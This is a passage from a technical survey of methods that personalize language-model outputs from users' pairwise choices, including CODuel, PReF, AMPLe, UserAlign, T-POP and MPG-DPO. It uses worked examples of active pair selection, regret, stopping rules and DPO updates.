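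The tests use three groups of 350 new students and topics that played no part in the method's design. In the first group, each student has one of eight hand-written profiles, such as an olympiad competitor who is bored by recipes or a history graduate who learns by being asked questions. In the second, each student has a different combination of traits such as preferred length and tone. The third adds two quirks per student, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

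Some regret is unavoidable because the system must show two different answers, and at least one of them is no better than the student's second choice. Puech and colleagues call the rest *excess regret*. The table splits CODuel's overall result from the previous section by group and sets it beside other methods, giving the share of random pairs' excess regret that each removed:

| Method | Eight profiles | Trait combinations | Traits and quirks |
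|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| CODuel's learner without sharing | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| HierTS, which learns the average student | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| One model for all students | 17% | 31% | 33% |

The single model does not adapt during a session. HierTS does, but it assumes that students vary by a fixed amount around an average, which it learns from earlier sessions. With the eight profiles, where students differ most from one another, HierTS did worse than the learner that used no data from other students. Puech and colleagues suggest that HierTS pulled its estimates towards an average that suited few of these students.

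Much of CODuel's advantage seems to come from learning how widely students vary, and therefore how far to trust the average. Sorting students into types seems to matter less. On the students used to develop the method, one Gaussian with a learned spread did as well as the mixture. When the researchers replaced the learned population with one narrow type, excess regret rose by 9–30% across the three test groups.

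Precise knowledge of a few earlier people was not a good substitute. Puech and colleagues tested a reference method that was given the exact choice probabilities of the eight profiles used in development. It scored 54% when students came from those same profiles, but only 23–33% on the three groups of new students, about the same as learning each student's preferences from scratch.

The benefit also grew over time and varied between types of student. CODuel's excess regret was 14–16% lower than that of the learner without sharing for the first quarter of students, and 27–31% lower for the last quarter. For an adult returning to study, CODuel scored 56%, compared with 33% for CoLSTIM, another method that learns each student separately. For a student retaking a failed course, CODuel scored 29% and CoLSTIM scored 25%.

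### When earlier users mislead

Any finite group of users will show some apparent patterns by chance, and a prior fitted to those patterns skews the estimate of the next user's preferences in an arbitrary direction. To guard against this, CODuel runs two learners, one with the shared prior and one without, and both predict every choice before the student makes it. The shared prior may influence which answers students see only after at least eight sessions, and only while the learner that uses it has predicted choices in completed sessions better than the other by more than half a standard error. Otherwise, CODuel learns each student's preferences from that student's choices alone.

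To test the gate, Puech and colleagues simulated 300 users whose preference vectors had no common structure. Without the gate, CODuel had 13% more excess regret than learning each user alone. With the gate, the difference was within the noise. The other sharing methods, which had no such gate, did 48–207% worse than learning alone. When every user instead belonged to one of two fixed types, CODuel had 76–85% less excess regret than when it learned each user alone. When users were scattered loosely around an average, it had 24–28% less.

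The gate tests whether sharing has helped on average, so it stays open when an unusual user arrives among typical ones. The broad component of the prior and that user's own answers then have to correct the estimate. Puech and colleagues offer no guarantee against harmful sharing, for example if the population changes over time.

### Why earlier users also need to differ

Learning the base rewards requires earlier users whose tastes differ. Suppose every earlier user valued brevity exactly twice as much as formality. Their choices would reveal only a combined score for the two, with no way to separate them. That score couldn't describe a new user who likes brief, informal answers, however many questions they answered. Adding even one user with a different ratio would help, whereas adding more users with the same ratio would not.

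Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a general condition. The paper starts from conflicting evidence. Some studies report gains from personalized reward models, while Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that unpersonalized ones often did as well or better. Kang asks when a system can learn the model behind PReF, with both the base rewards and the users' weights unknown, well enough that total regret stops growing.

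Together, the users' preference vectors must cover every direction in which an error in the base rewards could change the best response for someone. Users' choices can't reveal an error in a direction that none of their vectors cover. Vectors that span all the dimensions are sufficient. With six base rewards, that takes at least six users, none of whose vectors is a weighted sum of the others'. The vectors don't need to cover directions that never affect which response is best. For example, if all the available responses are equally polite, measuring politeness badly does no harm.

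Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed ceiling when the condition holds, even for a system that follows its current estimate and never experiments on purpose. If the condition fails, then by the theorem regret must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learner in a broad class. Logarithmic growth is slow (the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand), so such a system could still be useful.

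The theorems assume that a finite set of users keeps returning and that the best response beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. Kang's online simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. The theory therefore explains what a population of users must contain, but it gives little indication of how many questions a new user must answer.

Data from earlier users can be good for learning base rewards but useless as a prior over a new user's preferences. In Puech and colleagues' simulation, the 300 unstructured users had preferences pointing in every direction, as Kang's condition requires, but knowing the preferences of 299 of them did not help predict the last one's. For a short session to work well, earlier users need to be varied enough to show what people can differ on, and similar enough that some preferences are more likely than others.

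### The comparisons behind a short session

PReF can ask a new user just ten questions because it has already learned most of what it needs from earlier comparisons, about 110,000 of them in the PRISM tests. CODuel starts with no comparisons and learns from students as they use the tutor, so its first students get no help from earlier data, while its last students benefit from more than 8,000 choices made before theirs.

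PReF also needs many people to judge the same pairs. If each pair has only one judge, every column of the table has a single entry, and two users' choices may differ because of their tastes or because they read different texts. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most available datasets lack this overlap. The study of phone screens described earlier has some overlap, but on a small scale.

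The datasets researchers commonly use are limited in other ways too. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt to unseen users from a few examples, uses two of them. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, which gives little evidence about any one person's preferences. A set of Reddit summaries has about 3,750 judgments per person, but from only 40 people.

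The LoRe method reduces the need for different people to judge the same texts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes LoRe as building its base rewards from the embeddings of an existing reward model. Similar responses have similar embeddings, so different people's judgments of different but related texts can inform the same base reward. This works only to the extent that the embeddings capture the qualities people disagree about.

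Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gap by having GPT-4o role-play users, and later used the base rewards from Attributes with human volunteers. Role-play makes overlap easy to get, since a model can judge any pair as any profile. But the dimensions then come from seven traits that the researchers chose and from GPT-4o's predictions of what people with those traits prefer. Anything outside that range, such as whether an answer cites its sources, may be a missing feature as described earlier.

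## How the next pair is chosen and when to stop

Pădurean and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 suggestions for what to cook for dinner. Two were the same sentence, offering creamy garlic parmesan chicken with roasted vegetables, and a third differed only by adding mashed potatoes. A system that picks pairs at random might ask the user to choose between the two identical suggestions, and the choice would reveal nothing. Even when two responses differ, the user's choice adds little if earlier answers have already settled that difference, or if it doesn't help distinguish between the kinds of user who are still plausible.

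*Active selection* picks the next pair based on how informative the user's choice is expected to be, instead of drawing it at random.

### How much one answer can teach

This example reuses the three invented users, who are all equally likely before the first question. User A likes brevity and has θ = (2, 0), B likes formality and has θ = (0, 2), and C dislikes brevity and has θ = (−2, 0).

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the user will pick the first response with probability p, the uncertainty about their choice is

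H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty about the user's choice is 1 bit at 50%, 0.527 bits at 88% or 12%, and zero when the choice is certain. Some of it comes from not knowing which type of user is answering, and the rest comes from the user's own inconsistency. Only the first part measures how much the system can learn about the user from the answer. It equals the total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the user's type were known.

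For the pair z = (1, 0), which differs only in brevity, the chance of picking the first response is 88% for A, 50% for B and 12% for C. The average is 50%, so the uncertainty is a full bit. If the system knew the type, 0.527 bits would remain for A, 1 bit for B and 0.527 bits for C, or 0.685 on average. The answer is therefore worth 1 − 0.685 = 0.315 bits. The same calculation for two other pairs gives:

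| Pair | Chance of picking the first (A, B, C) | Average chance | Uncertainty about the choice | Left if the type were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer or longer, (1, 0) | 88%, 50%, 12% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| Briefer or more formal, (1, −1) | 88%, 12%, 12% | 37% | 0.953 | 0.527 | 0.426 |
| More or less formal, (0, 1) | 50%, 88%, 50% | 63% | 0.953 | 0.842 | 0.111 |

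The pair (1, −1) has a less balanced outcome than (1, 0) but is about a third more informative, because every type clearly prefers one of its two responses. Type B doesn't care about brevity, so it chooses at random in the brevity pair. The formality pair is the least informative of the three because neither A nor C cares about formality.

These values change with every answer. If the user picks the briefer response in the first pair, the beliefs move to 0.59 in A, 0.33 in B and 0.08 in C. Asking about brevity again would then yield 0.20 bits, while the pair (1, −1) would yield 0.46. A pair drawn at random is as likely to be another brevity question as the more informative one.

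### Halving the remaining possibilities

AMPLe picks the pair for which the chances of the two answers are closest to 50%, instead of calculating information directly. It computes these chances for every pair in its pool by averaging over its current belief about θ. Whichever response the user prefers, about half of the belief is on candidate values of θ that favour the other one, and the update reduces their weight. Oh and colleagues modelled this on binary search, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it.

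With the three example users, the rule would pick the brevity pair, whose outcome is exactly 50/50, over the more informative (1, −1), because it doesn't distinguish a pair that divides the candidates from one that leaves a candidate indifferent. This matters less when θ can take any value, since hardly any candidate then scores two different responses exactly the same. AMPLe also assumes that a user makes mistakes at the same rate, γ, on every pair. Under that assumption, the user's answer would be equally uncertain for every pair if θ were known, so the most balanced pair is also the most informative.

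Halving also tends to select pairs that are nearly tied for the user, where mistakes are most common. As the belief narrows around the user's true θ, any line that cuts it in half has to pass close to that θ, so the user's scores for the two responses are close. Late in a session, the user may have almost no preference between the responses shown.

In simulations, the rule still helped AMPLe. With AMPLe's update, responses based on estimates from the rule's pairs beat those based on estimates from random pairs 76% of the time. With the ordinary Bayesian update, they won only 48% of the time. The rule chooses pairs by the current belief, so a biased belief probably leads it to less useful pairs. In a test with four qualities of a summary, AMPLe's estimates settled within 20 rounds for a simulated user who never made mistakes and within 40 for one who sometimes did. Oh and colleagues prove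 that the estimate approaches the true θ and suspect, but do not prove, that the error shrinks exponentially.

AMPLe learned faster when the simulated user stayed with one prompt than when each round brought a new one. This is probably because a system that must use the user's latest prompt can choose only among responses to that prompt, and there may be no pair that splits the belief well. Developers can make a useful pair more likely by making the pool more varied. Oh and colleagues had their model write responses for randomly chosen preference vectors. Pădurean and colleagues produced half of their pool in the usual way and, for most tasks, the other half by having the model list interests that might bear on the question and then write one response for each.

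### Asking where the weights are least certain

PReF can instead write a pair to order. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a confidence set, which contains every preference vector that remains plausible after the answers so far. For a pair with feature difference z, the current estimate θ̂ predicts a score gap of θ̂ · z. The pair's uncertainty is the furthest that the gap could be from this prediction for any θ in the set:

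uncertainty(z) = max |θ · z − θ̂ · z|

Searching the exact set for this maximum would take too long, so they replace it with a larger, ellipsoid-shaped set around θ̂. The maximum is then proportional to

√(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where M = Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) zₛzₛᵀ + cI

M measures how much evidence the answers have given in each direction. Each past pair zₛ adds evidence along its own direction, and it adds most when pₛ, the estimated chance of picking the first response, is near 50%. The last term, in which c is the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix, starts every direction with the same small amount of evidence. Dividing by M makes the uncertainty large in directions with little evidence. In the proof, the size of the ellipsoid grows exponentially with the number of features, but it multiplies every pair's uncertainty equally, so it doesn't affect which pair ranks first.

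Suppose c is 1 and the user has made one choice, picking the briefer of two equally formal responses. With this penalty, as described earlier, the estimate is (0.40, 0) and p is 0.60, so the choice adds 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 to the evidence on brevity. The total is now 1.24 for brevity and 1 for formality. The uncertainty is √(1/1.24) = 0.90 for a pair that differs by one point in brevity and 1 for a pair that differs by one point in formality, so PReF would next present a pair that differs in formality.

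This pair was the least useful of the three according to the information calculation. The two results differ because the calculation assumed that only users A, B and C exist, and two of them don't care about formality. PReF doesn't assume this, and if a user's weight on formality could be anything, questions about brevity alone give no information about it. But when most users do fall into a few known types, PReF's rule will ask some questions about differences that are rare among them.

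For differences of a given size, the uncertainty is greatest in the direction where there is the least evidence. This direction, ν, is the eigenvector of M⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. PReF then steers the model to write one response with features ν/2 and another with features −ν/2, so that they differ by exactly ν. The model may miss these targets, because ν can require an odd combination of traits, such as confident, rude and brief. A version in the paper's appendix starts with a random prompt and pair, then chooses the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty in each later round. This version needs a supply of prompts other than the user's latest question.

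Shenfeld and colleagues compared this selection with random pairs for simulated users. PReF predicted preferences as well with 15 answers about selected pairs as with more than 40 answers about random pairs. The test doesn't show how PReF's rule would compare with AMPLe's or with a simpler way of avoiding redundant pairs.

### Testing the favourite against its strongest rival

UserAlign has the narrower aim of finding the best response in its pool. It always shows the response that scores highest under the current estimate θ̂, and pairs it with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any plausible θ.

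Suppose the pool has three answers to the compound-interest question: one brief and informal, with features (1, 0); one long and formal, with features (0, 1); and one long and informal, with features (0, 0). The user has already picked the briefer of two equally formal answers, so elimination leaves A and B. A fits that choice better, so the brief answer is the favourite. But if the user is B, the long, formal answer is better by 2 points, so UserAlign shows the user these two. If the user picks the brief one, only A remains, and the search stops because no other answer scores higher under any plausible θ.

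UserAlign skips comparisons that can't change the winner. If the pool also contained a brief, formal answer, with features (1, 1), that answer would be at least as good as any other for both A and B. With it as the favourite, the system could stop after the first choice without determining whether the user was A or B. PReF would still have to distinguish between them, because its estimate must also work for later prompts.

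Finding the rival requires solving one small optimisation problem for each response in the pool. Pădurean and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds per round for 20 texts with 64 features and 0.87 seconds for 40 images with 512 features, so a user wouldn't wait long for the next pair.

### When the questions can end

AMPLe and PReF stop after a number of comparisons set by the developer, and a tutoring session with CODuel ends when the student has no more questions. UserAlign instead checks after every answer whether to continue. It stops once no rival leads the favourite by more than a margin ε under any plausible θ. The developer chooses ε. Scores in these experiments can differ by at most 3. With a margin of 0.5, the system may return a response even if the user would choose the best one over it about 62% of the time.

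Pădurean and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the returned response scores within ε of the best one in the pool. Suppose the user's true θ is in the plausible set when the questions end. The best response's lead over the favourite under that θ is one of the leads over which B is the maximum, so it is at most B, which is at most ε. The rest of the proof shows that, with 95% probability, the set contains the true θ in every round of the session. This has to hold in every round because the system checks whether to stop after each answer. If the 95% applied to each round separately, the system would have many chances to stop by mistake in a long session.

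This guarantee applies to the slower version of the method, which doesn't use elimination. Most text experiments use 64 features, and with that many, the slower version can't discard its first preference vector until about the 450th answer, compared with the 24th for two features. Pădurean and colleagues capped sessions at 199 questions, and with ε at 0.5 or less, every run of the slower version reached the cap. They also prove an upper limit on the number of questions, but for 20 responses, 64 features and ε = 0.5, that limit is more than a billion.

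The version that needs only a few questions adds elimination, which treats every answer as correct. The short argument above still works as long as the answers are correct and the user's choices follow the linear score, but a single wrong click can void the guarantee.

Contradictory answers can make UserAlign stop asking questions, even though they would normally be a reason to ask more. When the answers leave no plausible θ, UserAlign falls back on the estimate it used to choose the favourite. No other response can score higher than the favourite under that estimate, so B becomes zero and the questions end.

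Even without its guarantee, the fast version did well in simulation. GPT-4o-mini, given a short description of a person, made the choices. The table gives the average number of questions and the win rate for several margins:

| Margin ε | Dinner (20 texts) | Travel (20 texts) | General questions (20 texts) | Game heroes (40 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0, 75% | 1.0, 74% | 1.0, 65% | 1.0, 58% |
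| 1 | 2.2, 85% | 2.0, 76% | 1.5, 71% | 7.6, 65% |
| 0.5 | 11.4, 100% | 11.6, 95% | 5.0, 85% | 34.1, 86% |
| 0 | 19.1, 99% | 20.7, 100% | 21.1, 96% | 49.3, 95% |

On general questions from an existing dataset, such as a request to describe Hamlet, 199 random pairs gave a win rate of 84%, compared with 96% for UserAlign after about 21 selected pairs. A shortage of answers is unlikely to be the only cause, because 199 should have been enough to close the gap. The simulated users' tastes probably don't match any weighting of the embedding exactly, so even a well-fitted estimate can rank the wrong response first. UserAlign depends less on the estimate being right because it has compared its top response directly with the strongest rivals.

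The bottom row can be compared with a much simpler method. If a user has a consistent ranking, a system can find their favourite among 20 responses with 19 comparisons by pairing the winner of each comparison with the next response. This needs no features, estimate or confidence set. With ε = 0, UserAlign used about as many questions for the texts, and for the 40 images it used 49 where the simple tournament would need 39. Pădurean and colleagues did not test such a tournament. UserAlign saves questions at larger margins, where it skips responses that are unlikely to be much better, and in larger pools.

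The UserAlign experiments included a pool of 1,000 dinner suggestions, for which a full tournament would take 999 comparisons. The suggestion UserAlign selected beat the default 87% of the time after five questions and 97% after 20, compared with 72% and 83% for random pairs. These rates don't measure how often the selected suggestion was the user's favourite. A randomly chosen suggestion already beat the default 52% of the time, so finding one that beat it was much easier than finding the best of the 1,000.

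### When every displayed response counts

A user choosing tonight's dinner loses little by reading a few unappealing suggestions on the way to a good one. In a tutoring session every answer counts, so Puech and colleagues measure the whole session by *strong regret*. For each question, this is

regret = 2U(best) − U(first) − U(second)

where U is how well an answer suits the student, and "best" is the most suitable answer available for that question. The session's regret is the sum over all its questions. Counting both answers means that a perfect answer beside a useless one still costs something. If students could recognise the worse answer at a glance and skip it, this measure would overstate their loss.

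The pair that teaches the most can be a poor one to show. Suppose the system can choose among all four combinations of brief or long and formal or informal, and the user has made one choice, so the beliefs are 0.59 in A, 0.33 in B and 0.08 in C. With U taken as the user's score for an answer, three of the possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair shown | Expected strong regret | Information (bits) |
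|---|---|---|
| Brief informal and brief formal | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Brief formal and long formal | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Brief informal and long formal | 2.00 | 0.46 |

The last pair is the most informative because each type of user clearly prefers one of its answers. This also means that every user sees one answer that is 2 points worse than the best available. The first pair consists of two brief answers that both suit the most likely type of user, but the choice between them reveals little.

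A *greedy* rule always shows the pair with the lowest expected regret, here the two brief answers. CODuel's one-step lookahead also counts regret later in the session. For each pair, it calculates how each possible outcome of the comparison would change the estimate of the user's preferences, and how much regret would follow if all later pairs were chosen greedily. It weights this later regret by the likelihood of each outcome, adds it to the pair's immediate regret, and picks the pair with the lowest total.

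If the same four kinds of answer are available in every later round, the greedy pairs shown in those rounds would have an expected regret of 0.91 per round after the two brief answers, and 0.40 after the most informative pair. Compared with showing the two brief answers, showing the informative pair raises expected regret by 1.02 in the current round and lowers it by 0.51 in each later round. The two options are equal if two rounds remain after the current one, and the informative pair is better if three or more remain. In the last round, there are no later rounds to benefit, so the lookahead choice is the same as the greedy one.

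The student's next questions are unknown, so CODuel averages over the 16 most recent questions from all sessions. Its lookahead also uses a simplified update. Each possible answer changes the probability that the student belongs to each group in the learned population, but not the estimate of where the student lies within a group.

On the students used to develop the method, the lookahead's excess regret was 0.5% lower than that of greedy pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that greedy pairs are also informative, since CODuel has to show two different teaching styles for every question and each choice between them updates the estimate. The lookahead leaves out this later learning, so it overstates what the system would lose by not showing an informative pair now. It also helps only by telling groups of students apart, and, as noted earlier, sorting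 these students into groups made little difference.

The methods that learned each student separately show a similar pattern. CoLSTIM explores deliberately, adding random noise to its estimates when it picks the first answer and favouring rivals with uncertain estimates for the second. Its excess regret was only 1–4% lower than that of CODuel's learner without sharing, which uses greedy pairs, the two styles with the highest estimated scores. This is consistent with PReF's 2.7-fold saving, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones, whereas greedy pairs already depend on everything the user has chosen so far. In the tutoring tests, greedy pairs left little for deliberate exploration to add.

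## How the estimate changes what the model produces

Methods differ in how they apply an estimate of a user's preferences to the model's responses. UserAlign leaves the model unchanged and uses the estimate to pick the best of several finished responses. CODuel uses it earlier, to choose the instruction under which the model writes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, adjust the choice of every word as the model writes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, go furthest with MPG-DPO, which keeps updating the model's weights as new comparisons come in.

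| System | Kept for each user | Extra work for each response | Effect on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | Nothing after the final choice | A pool of 20 texts or 40 images, and new comparisons | None |
| CODuel | Seven weights | One rating of six personas | The same weights apply to each new question |
| T-POP | A small reward network | At least 40 reward calculations per token | The network steers every later response |
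| MPG-DPO | A set of added model weights | None after training | Every later response changes, intended or not |

### Picking from a finished pool

The user in the first example had a weight of 3 on brevity and 1 on worked examples. Suppose the system has estimated these weights correctly and the model has written four explanations of compound interest, with each feature now scored anywhere from 0 to 1:

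| Answer | Brevity | Worked example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence definition | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Three paragraphs with a worked example | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Three paragraphs without one | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Five paragraphs, year by year | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The system returns the definition. A three-sentence worked example, with a brevity of 0.9, would have scored 3.7, and this user would pick it over the definition 67% of the time. But the model didn't write one, and selection can't return anything better than the best candidate in the pool, however good the estimate is.

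A larger pool raises this ceiling slowly. If the scores of a model's responses follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages 1.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, but the model has to write fifty times as many responses. Pădurean and colleagues list UserAlign's ready-made pool as a limitation and suggest steering what the model writes during the questioning.

A system that selects among candidates can also reuse one estimate across prompts, as Peng and colleagues did with screen designs. It still has to generate and score a pool of candidates for every prompt, but the user doesn't have to answer any more questions.

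### Choosing the instruction

Before the model writes anything, CODuel chooses two of its six tutor personas with the help of ratings of how well each suits the question. Puech and colleagues put the cost of these ratings at about $0.03 per 1,000 questions.

Puech and colleagues computed reference results in hindsight that indicate how far a preferred persona carries over to new questions. Showing every student the same pair of personas, the one that did best on the development data, removed only 5–22% of the excess regret of random pairs. Finding the best pair for each student and keeping it for all 24 questions removed 66–76%. Letting the pair change with the question, under one set of weights per student, removed 81–85%. Most of the possible gain therefore came from knowing which styles a student liked in general, and a smaller part came from matching the style to the question.

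The catalogue of personas also limits how well the responses can suit a student, and the regret figures don't include this limit. They measure the distance to the best of the six personas, so they don't increase when a student would have liked a seventh style much better.

An instruction also works only as far as the model follows it. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained personas into the model instead of describing them in a prompt. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's large weight matrices and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each. Training changes only the thin matrices, which together form an *adapter*. Each persona had its own adapter, and a small classifier picked one or two adapters based on the wording of the request. When the same classifier picked the persona for both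 methods, a judging model preferred the adapter's response to the prompted one 62% of the time.

All users share the same personas, so this method doesn't need a separate adapter for each user. It learned from written criticism of its responses rather than from comparisons, but a system like CODuel could choose among such adapters as easily as among prompts. Blending adapters can add personas to the set, but not reliably. On requests for a warm and concise answer, a blend beat the warm adapter 89% of the time and the concise adapter 72% of the time. On requests for a warm and thorough answer, a blend beat the thorough adapter only 47% of the time.

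### Steering each token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and T-POP adds a personal term to that probability:

score(v) = π(v | text so far) + ω · r(text so far, v)

Here v is a candidate token, π is the unmodified model, r is a reward function learned from this user's comparisons, and ω is the reward's weight. At each position, T-POP appends the token with the highest score.

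Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0.5. With a reward weight of ω = 0, T-POP chooses the first token because it is more probable. With ω = 1, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so it chooses the second. With ω = 5, they are 1.1 and 2.8, but a third token with a probability of only 0.001 and a reward of 0.6 scores 3.0 and is chosen instead. In the experiments, scores for matching the user's preference peaked at ω = 1 and fell at 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward being strong enough to interfere with the model's ability to write.

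T-POP learns r and uses it at the same time:

1. The user sends a prompt, and T-POP starts two responses side by side.
2. At each position, it takes the 40 most probable next tokens for each response and merges the two lists.
3. The first response gets the token with the highest score.
4. The second response gets the token with the highest score after T-POP adds a bonus for uncertainty.
5. After at most 128 tokens the user picks one of the two responses, and T-POP retrains r on all of this user's comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula and a penalty on large weights.

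The bonus has the same form as PReF's measure of uncertainty, √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V adds up the evidence from earlier pairs. But r is now a neural network with no fixed list of features, so z holds the difference between the two texts' gradients instead of their features. These gradients describe how each text's reward would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The bonus favors a second response that differs from the first and from pairs the user has already judged. After the learning phase, T-POP stops asking questions and writes only the first response.

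Qu and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for up to 100 rounds. GPT-4o played the user and was instructed to prefer answers that were as creative, verbose, concise or uplifting as possible. Scores from a separate reward model rose sharply over the first 20 rounds, peaked between rounds 40 and 60, and then stayed level or fell slightly, probably because the network was overfitting. Averaged over all the tests, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet, the best competing method. Amulet also steers a frozen model, but it uses a written description of the preference. Almost all of the difference came from two of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods scored practically the same, at 0.535 and 0.533.

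GPT-4o also judged the results and preferred T-POP's responses to the unmodified model's 94% of the time. Simply writing the wanted quality into the prompt won only slightly less often, at 89% on average, and the two methods tied at 88% for concise answers. T-POP had to infer the preference from choices, whereas the prompt stated it. The results suggest that a user who can state a preference in one word has little reason to answer 40 questions. The case for T-POP therefore depends on preferences that people can recognise but not describe, which the simulated users in these tests did not have.

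There is also a mismatch in how T-POP uses its reward function, which it trains on the user's comparisons of finished responses but applies to unfinished ones when steering. The first ten words of an answer reveal little about whether the whole answer will be concise.

The reward network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and takes a text embedding as input. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the network has about a million weights per user. The larger computational load comes during writing. Scoring 40 candidates at each of 128 positions takes 5,120 reward calculations for one short response, and more in the learning phase, when T-POP writes two responses from the merged list.

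### Updating the weights with new comparisons

MPG-DPO stands for multidimensional preference-guided online direct preference optimization. It applies the DPO update to pairs of responses that the current model generates, and uses the user's past choices to decide which pairs to ask about.

For that decision it scores responses from 0 to 1 on five qualities (correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning). Each choice then limits how the user can be weighing these qualities. Suppose there are only two, correctness and clarity, with weights that add up to 1. The user once picked a response that was 0.4 more correct and 0.2 less clear than its rival, so their weight on clarity can't exceed 2/3. Another time they gave up 0.2 in correctness for 0.6 in clarity, so it can't be below 1/4. The current model now writes three responses:

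| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Score if clarity weighs 2/3 | Score if clarity weighs 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Q is clearer than P but scores lower at both extremes of the weightings consistent with the user's earlier answers, and so at every weighting in between. MPG-DPO therefore drops Q. Either P or R could still be better for this user, because R scores 0.10 higher at one extreme and P scores 0.15 higher at the other. If the user now picks P, the weight on clarity can be at most 1/2.

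Zhang and colleagues call this a *preference cone*, the set of all score differences that past choices imply are improvements. The remaining weightings are the ones elimination would leave, so the filter, like elimination, has the weakness of treating answers as correct. As a partial safeguard, MPG-DPO ignores a new answer when building the cone if every remaining weighting contradicts it by more than a set margin.

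One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A regression model predicts their scores on the five qualities, with a margin of error, from the scores of responses that earlier rounds compared.
3. MPG-DPO discards a response if another one beats it under every remaining weighting, even after allowing for the margin of error.
4. Among the rest, it looks for the pair with the strongest disagreement. For each pair it finds the largest lead that each response has under any remaining weighting, again allowing for error, and takes the smaller of the two. It picks the pair for which this number is highest. For P and R in the example, with exact scores, the number is 0.10.
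5. The user chooses, an evaluator scores the two responses, and MPG-DPO updates the cone.
6. The choice also updates the policy.

The policy update is

π_new = π − η ∇[−log σ(β (h(chosen) − h(rejected)))], where h(y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here η is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The update uses the ordinary DPO loss on one fresh pair. The five scores and the cone influence the model only through the choice of that pair.

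Programs supplied all the labels. Kimi-K3, a large language model, made the choices in the main experiments, and a smaller evaluator model scored the qualities. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of comparisons. They describe this number as three passes over the training prompts in batches of 64 and don't give a total. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a collection of tens of thousands, so three full passes would require far more answers than any one person would give. MPG-DPO also needed labelled comparisons before the first round to set up the cone, and training progressed more slowly without them.

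Across three models of about 7 billion parameters, MPG-DPO's win rates were 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points higher than those of online DPO, which compares two responses from the current policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 60.7% compared with 59.0%. The gains were small but consistent, and results varied by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs. The rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell back to about 59% when the filter was removed, or when the pair was chosen at random from the responses that passed it. With better quality scores, from Kimi-K2.6 instead of the smaller evaluator, the lead over online DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, grew from 1.4 points to 3.5.

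To test personalization, Zhang and colleagues had three other language models each act as the user and then judge the result. MPG-DPO had the highest average each time, by 0.1 to about 1.3 points. But these simulated users were general-purpose judges with no profiles, and they probably apply mostly the same standards for a good answer. The evidence for personalization would be stronger if training for one judge produced responses that another judge rated lower.

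They also prove that, under their assumptions, the share of questions about responses the cone already rules out shrinks towards zero as the method asks more questions. This guarantee applies to the learned cone, which may not match the user's real preferences.

### When the policy moves, so do the pairs

The interactive methods UserAlign, PReF, CODuel and T-POP don't update the language model's weights. UserAlign also keeps the same pool of responses throughout the questioning, so a wrong click may send the search in the wrong direction but can't remove a response from the pool. CODuel's personas also generate responses the same way throughout. T-POP is more vulnerable to early mistakes because its reward network shapes both responses in the next pair, and only the second includes a bonus that works against repetition.

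In MPG-DPO, every pair comes from the policy as updated on the user's previous answers. This helps the user notice new faults that an update may introduce, such as responses so short that they leave out a step, because those faults appear only in the updated model's responses. But the model may stop producing the alternatives the user would need to see to correct it.

The drift penalty determines how quickly this happens. With the penalty in place, the best policy for a reward r multiplies the original model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model writes brief and long answers equally often, and a few misread pairs have led it to a reward 2 points higher for brief ones, although the user prefers long ones. Once training has settled on that reward, the effect on a pool of eight responses depends on β:

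| Penalty strength β | Share of brief answers | Chance that eight responses include a long one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 14% |

At β = 0.5, about six pools in seven contain no long answer, so the user can't show that they like long answers. Even in the seventh, MPG-DPO might discard the long answer if the same misread pairs had shaped the cone. A stronger penalty keeps alternatives available, but it limits correct changes just as much. At β = 2, a user who really prefers brief answers by 2 points would still get a long one about a quarter of the time. Because π_ref remains the original model rather than the previous round's model, the penalty applies to the total change across rounds, even if each round's change is small.

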